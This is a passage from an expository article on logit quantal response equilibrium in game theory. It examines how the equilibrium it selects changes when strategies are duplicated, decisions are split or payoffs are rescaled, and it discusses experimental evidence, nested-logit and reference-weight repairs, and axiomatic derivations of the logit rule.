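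The model also addresses the objection about units, because doubling all payoffs halves the stopping λ and leaves predicted behaviour unchanged. Compte cites a 2000 experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber in which rescaling all payoffs had little effect on behaviour, contrary to the prediction of logit QRE with a fixed λ. He sees no reason to expect the same λ across games, since some games are easier to learn than others.

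But the analyst still has to choose how players adjust. In Ochs's game, if players moved halfway towards their logit response in each round, the stopping λ would rise from 2.46 to about 4.55 and the prediction would shift to (0.60, 0.26). For any λ, learning in this game would be stable if adjustment were gradual enough. Compte acknowledges that slower adjustment brings the predictions closer to Nash equilibrium. A free choice of learning process has in effect replaced the free parameter, though experimenters could in principle observe that process directly.

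In extensive-form games, the result also depends on what players learn about. In Compte's version of the centipede game, players choose a date to exit and learn how well each date does. If they instead learned about each move separately, as in agent QRE, their logit responses would settle one move at a time, from the end of the game backwards. Precision could then rise without limit, and players would learn to take the money at once, which experienced subjects seldom do.

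## Objections from the way a game is written down

Compte's prediction for the centipede game depends on whether players learn about exit dates or about separate moves, although both versions describe the same choices and payoffs. Logit QRE has a similar problem. Its principal branch can end at a different Nash equilibrium if an analyst lists a strategy twice, splits one decision into two, or measures one player's payoffs in different units.

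Many theorists hold that a solution concept should not depend on how a game is written down, a requirement known as invariance. In 1952, F. B. Thompson treated two game trees as strategically equivalent if they share the same reduced normal form. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that a solution should be the same for all equivalent games. They reasoned that the analyst chooses the tree or table that represents a real decision problem, and that this choice should not affect which decisions are correct. They also counted a strategy as redundant if its payoffs duplicate those of another strategy or of a lottery over other strategies.

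Nash equilibrium meets this standard of invariance, since merging two copies of a strategy just adds their probabilities. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) describes invariance as the absence of framing effects and requires refinements of Nash equilibrium to satisfy it too. But its solutions are sets of equilibria, whereas the logit branch selects a single equilibrium.

### Two names for one strategy

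Take the coordination game in which two players get 3 each at (A, A), 2 each at (B, B) and nothing otherwise. The principal branch leads to (A, A). Now list B twice for each player, as B₁ and B₂, with any combination of the two paying 2 each. If x is the probability of A, each copy of B has the same expected payoff as before, but there are two of them, so the logit equation becomes

x/(1 − x) = ½ exp(λ(5x − 2)).

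| λ | Pr(A), B listed once | Pr(A), B listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.01 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 |

A is the better action only if the opponent plays it more than 40% of the time. Uniform play puts 50% on A when there are two strategies but only 33% when there are three, so the branch now leads to B. The equilibrium (A, A) is still a limit of logit QREs, but these QREs lie on a separate curve that starts at λ ≈ 1.02.

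The second copy of B has the same effect as a bonus of ln(2)/λ for playing B. This bonus goes to zero as λ grows, but its effect at smaller λ leads the branch to the other equilibrium. If only one player's B is listed twice, the effect is too weak and the branch still leads to (A, A).

Hilbe (2011), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, gives an example based on an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Two players get 180 cents each if both choose High, 90 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. The column player can also choose a safe option worth 40, which gives the row player 160 from Low and 0 from High. The safe option is never part of a Nash equilibrium, because whatever the row player does, the better of High and Low gives the column player an expected payoff of at least 60. In the laboratory, though, the row player's payoff from Low against the safe option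 strongly affected how people coordinated. Logit QRE, unlike Nash equilibrium, predicts such an effect.

The branch leads to both players choosing High when there is one safe option, and to both choosing Low when there are two identical ones. Under uniform play, the row player faces a safe option a third of the time in the first case and half the time in the second. Low then pays the row player an average of 83 against 60 for High in the first case, and 102.5 against 45 in the second. Low's advantage disappears in the first case once the column player starts to favour High, but the larger advantage in the second case does not. Responding to unused options helps logit QRE fit the experiment, but it also makes the prediction depend on how many times the analyst lists them.

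Deleting duplicates before computing anything can work only if the copies are exact. If one of Hilbe's safe options paid a fraction of a cent more than the other, there would be no duplicate to delete, but the branch would behave almost exactly as before. Using the reduced normal form does not remove even exact duplicates like B₁ and B₂. It merges plans only if they differ solely at points the plans themselves rule out, whereas B₁ and B₂ lead to different end points.

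Hilbe also proved that no other smooth formula would solve the problem. If a rule assigns a prediction to every payoff table, keeps the same prediction when one of the opponent's strategies is duplicated, and never rates a strictly dominated strategy highest, then it cannot be differentiable in the payoffs.

The proof lists one of the opponent's strategies three times and raises the player's payoff slightly against some of the copies. Raising it against one copy or against two gives the same table once duplicates are removed, with one column at the old payoff and one at the new, so both changes must have the same effect on the prediction. For a differentiable rule, the effect of two small changes is the sum of their separate effects, so the extra change must have no effect. The same argument applies to each copy, so raising the payoff against all three has no effect either. But that is equivalent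 to raising it against the original strategy, so the prediction cannot depend on the player's payoffs at all, and the rule would sometimes rate a dominated strategy highest.

The theorem applies to logit QRE at a finite λ, where the probabilities on any one branch usually vary smoothly with payoffs. It does not apply to the limiting logit equilibrium, which can jump when payoffs change, but the coordination game shows that the limit has the same defect. Hilbe concludes that differentiable concepts are useful for analysing a game already well specified, but unsuitable for theory, where nobody knows which table is right. This conclusion seems too strong for results that hold under every reasonable listing, but it is a fair objection to relying on an equilibrium selection that a second listing would reverse.

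### One choice or two

Duplicated options were a problem for logit models of individual choice long before QRE. In the standard example, which Ling and colleagues use, a commuter is equally happy with a car, a red bus and a blue bus. The logit rule gives each option a probability of 1/3. But the colour of a bus should not matter, so one would expect the commuter to take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

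If the commuter first chooses between car and bus and then picks a colour, agent QRE gives the expected probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 at every λ. Similarly, if each player in the coordination game first chooses between A and B and only then picks a copy of B, the first choice follows the original equation and the branch again leads to (A, A).

Splitting a decision can also change the selection when there are no duplicate actions. In Zhang's three-action game, the branch ends with both players choosing action 2, and action 1 is the best reply whenever the opponent plays it at least half the time. Suppose each player first decides whether to play action 1 and, if not, then chooses between actions 2 and 3. Uniform play now gives action 1 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Action 1 is then the best reply, so its probability rises above 1/2 as soon as λ is positive and can never fall back.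 The agent branch therefore ends with both players choosing action 1.

Neither player learns anything between the two steps, and the three complete plans have the same payoffs as the original three actions, so normal-form QRE on the reduced table does not change. But an analyst who uses the agent form to avoid careless planning at unlikely information sets makes equilibrium selection depend on how the tree divides up decisions.

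Sequential equilibrium can also change when a move is split in two. In the earlier game, player 2 sees that player 1 has entered but not whether by route X or route Y, and player 1 stays out in one sequential equilibrium. If player 1 instead chooses first whether to enter and then which route to take, the second choice and player 2's reply form a subgame. In that subgame, X is better than Y for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 replies A, player 1 enters, and staying out is no longer a sequential equilibrium. Agent QRE leads to entry by X in both trees, so in this game it is less sensitive to the split than sequential equilibrium.

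### Ten times the payoff

Utility in game theory has no natural unit. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten changes neither that player's preferences over lotteries nor the game's Nash equilibria. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same factor only changes the scale of λ, as Bland and Turocy show, but rescaling one player's payoffs is equivalent to giving that player a different λ.

In the normal form of the entry game, the branch leads to the entrant staying out, because the incumbent becomes careless about its response as entry becomes rare. If the incumbent's payoffs are ten times as large, its equation changes from q = 1/(1 + exp(−λp)) to

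q = 1/(1 + exp(−10λp)),

where p is the probability of In and q the probability of Accommodate. The entrant's equation does not change. Each pair in the table gives p first, then q.

| λ | Original payoffs | Incumbent's payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.29, 0.54 | 0.59, 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.14, 0.54 | 0.73, 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.02, 0.51 | 0.88, 1.00 |
| Limit | Out, 1/2 | In, 1 |

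With the larger payoffs, the incumbent becomes likely to accommodate before entry has become rare. Its probability of accommodating passes 5/6 at λ ≈ 0.32, after which the entrant prefers to enter. The selected equilibrium changes when the incumbent's payoffs are multiplied by about 2.5.

The agent branch ends at In and Accommodate whatever the payoff units, since this game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. In other games, the units can change the limit even in the agent form. For example, both forms coincide in the simultaneous-move game with payoffs of (4, 2) at (A, A) and (7, 1) at (B, B). The branch leads to (B, B) in that game, but to (A, A) if player 2's payoffs are multiplied by ten.

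In an experiment, a researcher can measure both players' payoffs in dollars and test whether the players share a common λ. In a theoretical model of a regulator and a firm, or a union and an employer, there may be no common unit. One could divide each player's payoffs by the difference between that player's highest and lowest payoffs. In the entry game, this triples the scale of the incumbent's payoffs relative to the entrant's, which switches the selection to In. But the result depends on extreme payoffs that may never matter. Adding a disastrous action that the incumbent would never choose would widen its payoff range and lower its effective precision everywhere else.

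### People respond to presentation too

If logit QRE is meant to describe behaviour, its sensitivity to presentation may be a merit, provided people are sensitive in the same way. Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, gave subjects various two-person decision problems both as trees and as tables. The equilibrium outcomes were the same in all the games, but the presentation significantly affected what people chose. Subjects were much more likely to use and fear incredible threats when they saw a one-stage table than when they saw a multistage tree.

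In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, McKelvey and Palfrey acknowledge that agent QRE violates invariance "in systematic ways", but they treat this as evidence for the model because they show that the violations match some experimental findings.

The entry game shows the same pattern if agent QRE describes players who see a tree and normal-form QRE describes players who see a table. In the table at λ = 2, the incumbent is about four times as likely to choose Fight as in the tree, and the entrant hardly ever enters, so threats are both more common and more effective.

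People might instead overlook the order of moves when they read a table. Schotter and colleagues were surprised to find that presentation mattered most in the simplest games, where the order of moves should be easiest to recognize. This is evidence against confusion as the whole explanation. But the logit account does not obviously predict this pattern either, because the effects it predicts depend on payoffs and reach probabilities, and can be small in a simple game.

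Presentation does not always matter much. In 2004, Robert Oxoby and Kendra McLeish found no statistically significant difference in ultimatum bargaining between responders who reacted to an actual offer and those who stated in advance how they would react to every possible offer. Hu and colleagues found only a small difference in how people played the centipede game when it was shown as a tree and when it was shown as a reduced list of plans.

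These experiments compare trees with tables, so they also do not support the other two violations. They do not show that giving a strategy a second name doubles its appeal, or that people's choices depend on the units in which an analyst measures their utility. The bus example suggests that people would ignore an obvious duplicate. The descriptive defence therefore works best for the difference between the agent form and the normal form.

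### Grouping similar actions

Nested logit, a standard repair in models of individual choice, puts similar options into groups. With a parameter τ between 0 and 1 for each group, the probability of action a is proportional to

exp(λuₐ/τ) × [Σ꜀ exp(λu꜀/τ)]^(τ−1),

where c runs over the actions in a's group. An action in a group of its own has its usual weight, exp(λuₐ). A group of n identical actions has a total weight of n^τ exp(λu), so two copies count as 2^τ actions. At τ = 1 they count as two, as in ordinary logit, and as τ goes to zero they count as one.

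In the coordination game with two copies of B, grouping the copies raises the starting probability of A from 1/3 to 1/(1 + 2^τ). The branch leads to A when this probability is above 0.4, that is, when τ is below about 0.58. A partial repair is therefore enough to restore the original selection.

Ling and colleagues extended nested logit to two-player zero-sum games in extensive form. Their nested-logit QRE gives each information set its own noise parameter and can group actions within an information set by adding an intermediate choice. The solution is unique, and ordinary normal-form QRE is the special case in which all the parameters are equal and there is no grouping. The separate parameters allow one player to be more precise than the other. Changing a single zero-sum payoff matrix cannot always reproduce this difference. In symmetric rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players still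 use the same strategy if the prizes change but the game stays symmetric.

The analyst has to supply the groups, which Ling and colleagues assume are known in advance. Deciding whether two options belong in the same group is easy for buses that differ only in colour, and harder for marketing plans that share a budget but not an audience.

A non-uniform reference strategy is simpler. Each action a gets a reference weight r(a), and its probability is proportional to r(a) exp(λuₐ). Hou's variant of logit QRE uses this rule, as does magnetic mirror descent, with a magnet as the reference. Giving A a weight of 1/2 and each copy of B a weight of 1/4 restores the original coordination game exactly at every λ. An analyst who splits a decision can also choose weights that keep the starting probabilities at 1/3 each. The agent branch may still diverge later, because players respond to the noise in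 their own second choice.

The drawback is that the equilibrium selected now depends partly on the reference. In the coordination game, the branch leads to A if the reference probability of A is above 0.4 and to B if it is below. More generally, if the reference is close enough to any strict equilibrium, the branch ends at that equilibrium. The reference therefore plays much the same role as the prior in Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, and needs its own justification.

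Both repairs also give up monotonicity, the axiom that better actions must be more likely. If each bus becomes very slightly better than the car, the commuter should still take the car more often than the red bus, which violates the axiom. Defenders of QRE rely on monotonicity when critics object that the model can fit anything. An analyst who can choose groups or reference weights after seeing the data recovers much of the freedom that the axiom removed.

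### Deriving logit from axioms

Recent work starts from axioms about solutions instead of a formula for noise. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) considers people who play two unrelated games at once, such as poker and rock-paper-scissors, and receive the sum of the payoffs. A solution concept *permits bracketing* if playing a solution of each game independently is always a solution of the combined game. Nash equilibrium and logit QRE both permit bracketing, but probit QRE does not.

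Suppose a solution concept permits bracketing, treats all players alike, and never makes an action more likely than one with a higher expected payoff. Sandomirskiy and colleagues proved that its solutions must then be either all Nash equilibria or all logit QREs with the same λ in every game.

The proof uses one-person choices between x and 0. Suppose first that a player choosing between 1 and 0 never mistakenly chooses 0. If some other game had a solution in which a player sometimes made a mistake that lost 0.1, one could combine eleven copies of that game with the choice between 1 and 0. Making all eleven small mistakes would lose 1.1 and have positive probability, while making only the large mistake would lose 1 and have probability zero. This violates the requirement that worse actions are never more likely than better ones, so in this case players never make mistakes of any size, and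 every solution is a Nash equilibrium.

If the player does sometimes choose 0 over 1, the axioms imply that actions with equal expected payoffs have equal probabilities. Now combine three choices, worth x, y and x + y. Getting the first two right and the third wrong pays x + y, and so does getting only the third right. These two outcomes must be equally likely. Let o(x) be the odds of choosing x over 0, which is the probability of a correct choice divided by the probability of a mistake. Then

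o(x + y) = o(x) o(y).

Taking logarithms shows that the log-odds of a correct choice at x + y equal the sum of the log-odds at x and at y. Since the log-odds cannot fall as the stakes rise, they must equal λx for some constant λ, which is the logit rule.

The axioms give a reason other than convenience to prefer logit to other kinds of noise, but they also make the problem of duplicates harder to avoid. If equal payoffs imply equal probabilities, two copies of B must together be twice as likely as one action with the same payoff. Nested logit and reference weights avoid this only by violating one of the axioms. Sandomirskiy and colleagues state that their axioms do not rule out framing effects.

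Adding payoffs across games also requires common units. Sandomirskiy and colleagues derive a scale for each player from preferences over outcomes of separate interactions, but that scale is unique only up to a multiplicative factor. If players are assumed to be alike, they all have the same λ. Without that assumption, each player may have a different λ, and some may best-respond exactly while others make logit errors. The theorem also requires λ to stay the same from game to game. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber rejected that hypothesis experimentally in 2000.

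A second theorem weakens the condition on payoffs. One action must now be more likely than another only if its payoff distribution is better in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every threshold and a higher chance of exceeding some. The result is *statistic response equilibrium*, in which players summarise each action's payoff distribution X by a single number Φ(X) and respond to that number instead of the expected payoff. In the logit version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λΦ(X)). The statistic Φ must be an average, with fixed weights, of terms of the form

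(1/a) ln E[exp(aX)],

where negative values of a express aversion to risk and positive values a taste for it. The expected payoff, the minimum and the maximum are limiting cases. If changing the scale of the payoffs must not change how players rank lotteries, Φ reduces to a weighted average of those three.

Even a small weight on the minimum can change which equilibrium the branch selects. Suppose both players in the normal form of the entry game, with its original payoffs, put a weight of 0.9 on the expected payoff and 0.1 on the minimum. Accommodating guarantees the incumbent at least 1, whereas fighting could leave it with 0. Its advantage from accommodating is therefore 0.9p + 0.1 instead of p, and no longer disappears as p, the probability of entry, approaches 0. The incumbent eventually accommodates with probability close to 1, and the entrant enters.

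With a weight of 0.2 on the minimum, the incumbent still accommodates in the limit, but the entrant stays out. The incumbent might fight at every finite λ, so the entrant always counts the worst case of −5, and entering is worth at most −0.2. In the limit the incumbent never fights and entering would give the entrant 1 for certain, so the limit is not a Nash equilibrium. Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that the version of their concept with exact best responses exists in every game only if the minimum and maximum have no weight.

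Statistic response equilibrium addresses a different weakness of logit QRE, its assumption that players care only about expected payoffs. No choice of Φ solves the problem of duplicated strategies, because two identical actions have the same statistic and therefore the same probability.

### When any equilibrium will do

These violations matter little to someone who only wants to compute some Nash equilibrium. Every limit of logit QREs is a Nash equilibrium of the table it was computed from. Adding up the probabilities of duplicates, or restoring the original units, turns it into a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the same value, so it makes little difference which one the program finds.

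Dependence on the description can be useful, because running the algorithm again with B listed twice, with one player's payoffs rescaled or with a different reference strategy may lead to an equilibrium that the first run missed. Sandomirskiy and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Eilon Solan and Omri Solan that every Nash equilibrium is a limit of logit QREs if the payoffs may also change slightly along the way, by amounts that vanish in the limit. Reaching a particular equilibrium thus does not require any single description, but the theorem does not show which changes to try.

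The agent form guarantees a sequential equilibrium for the tree that the program receives, but splitting or merging moves can change which equilibria are sequential. Someone who wants a sequential equilibrium should therefore give the program a tree that reflects when the players actually make their decisions.
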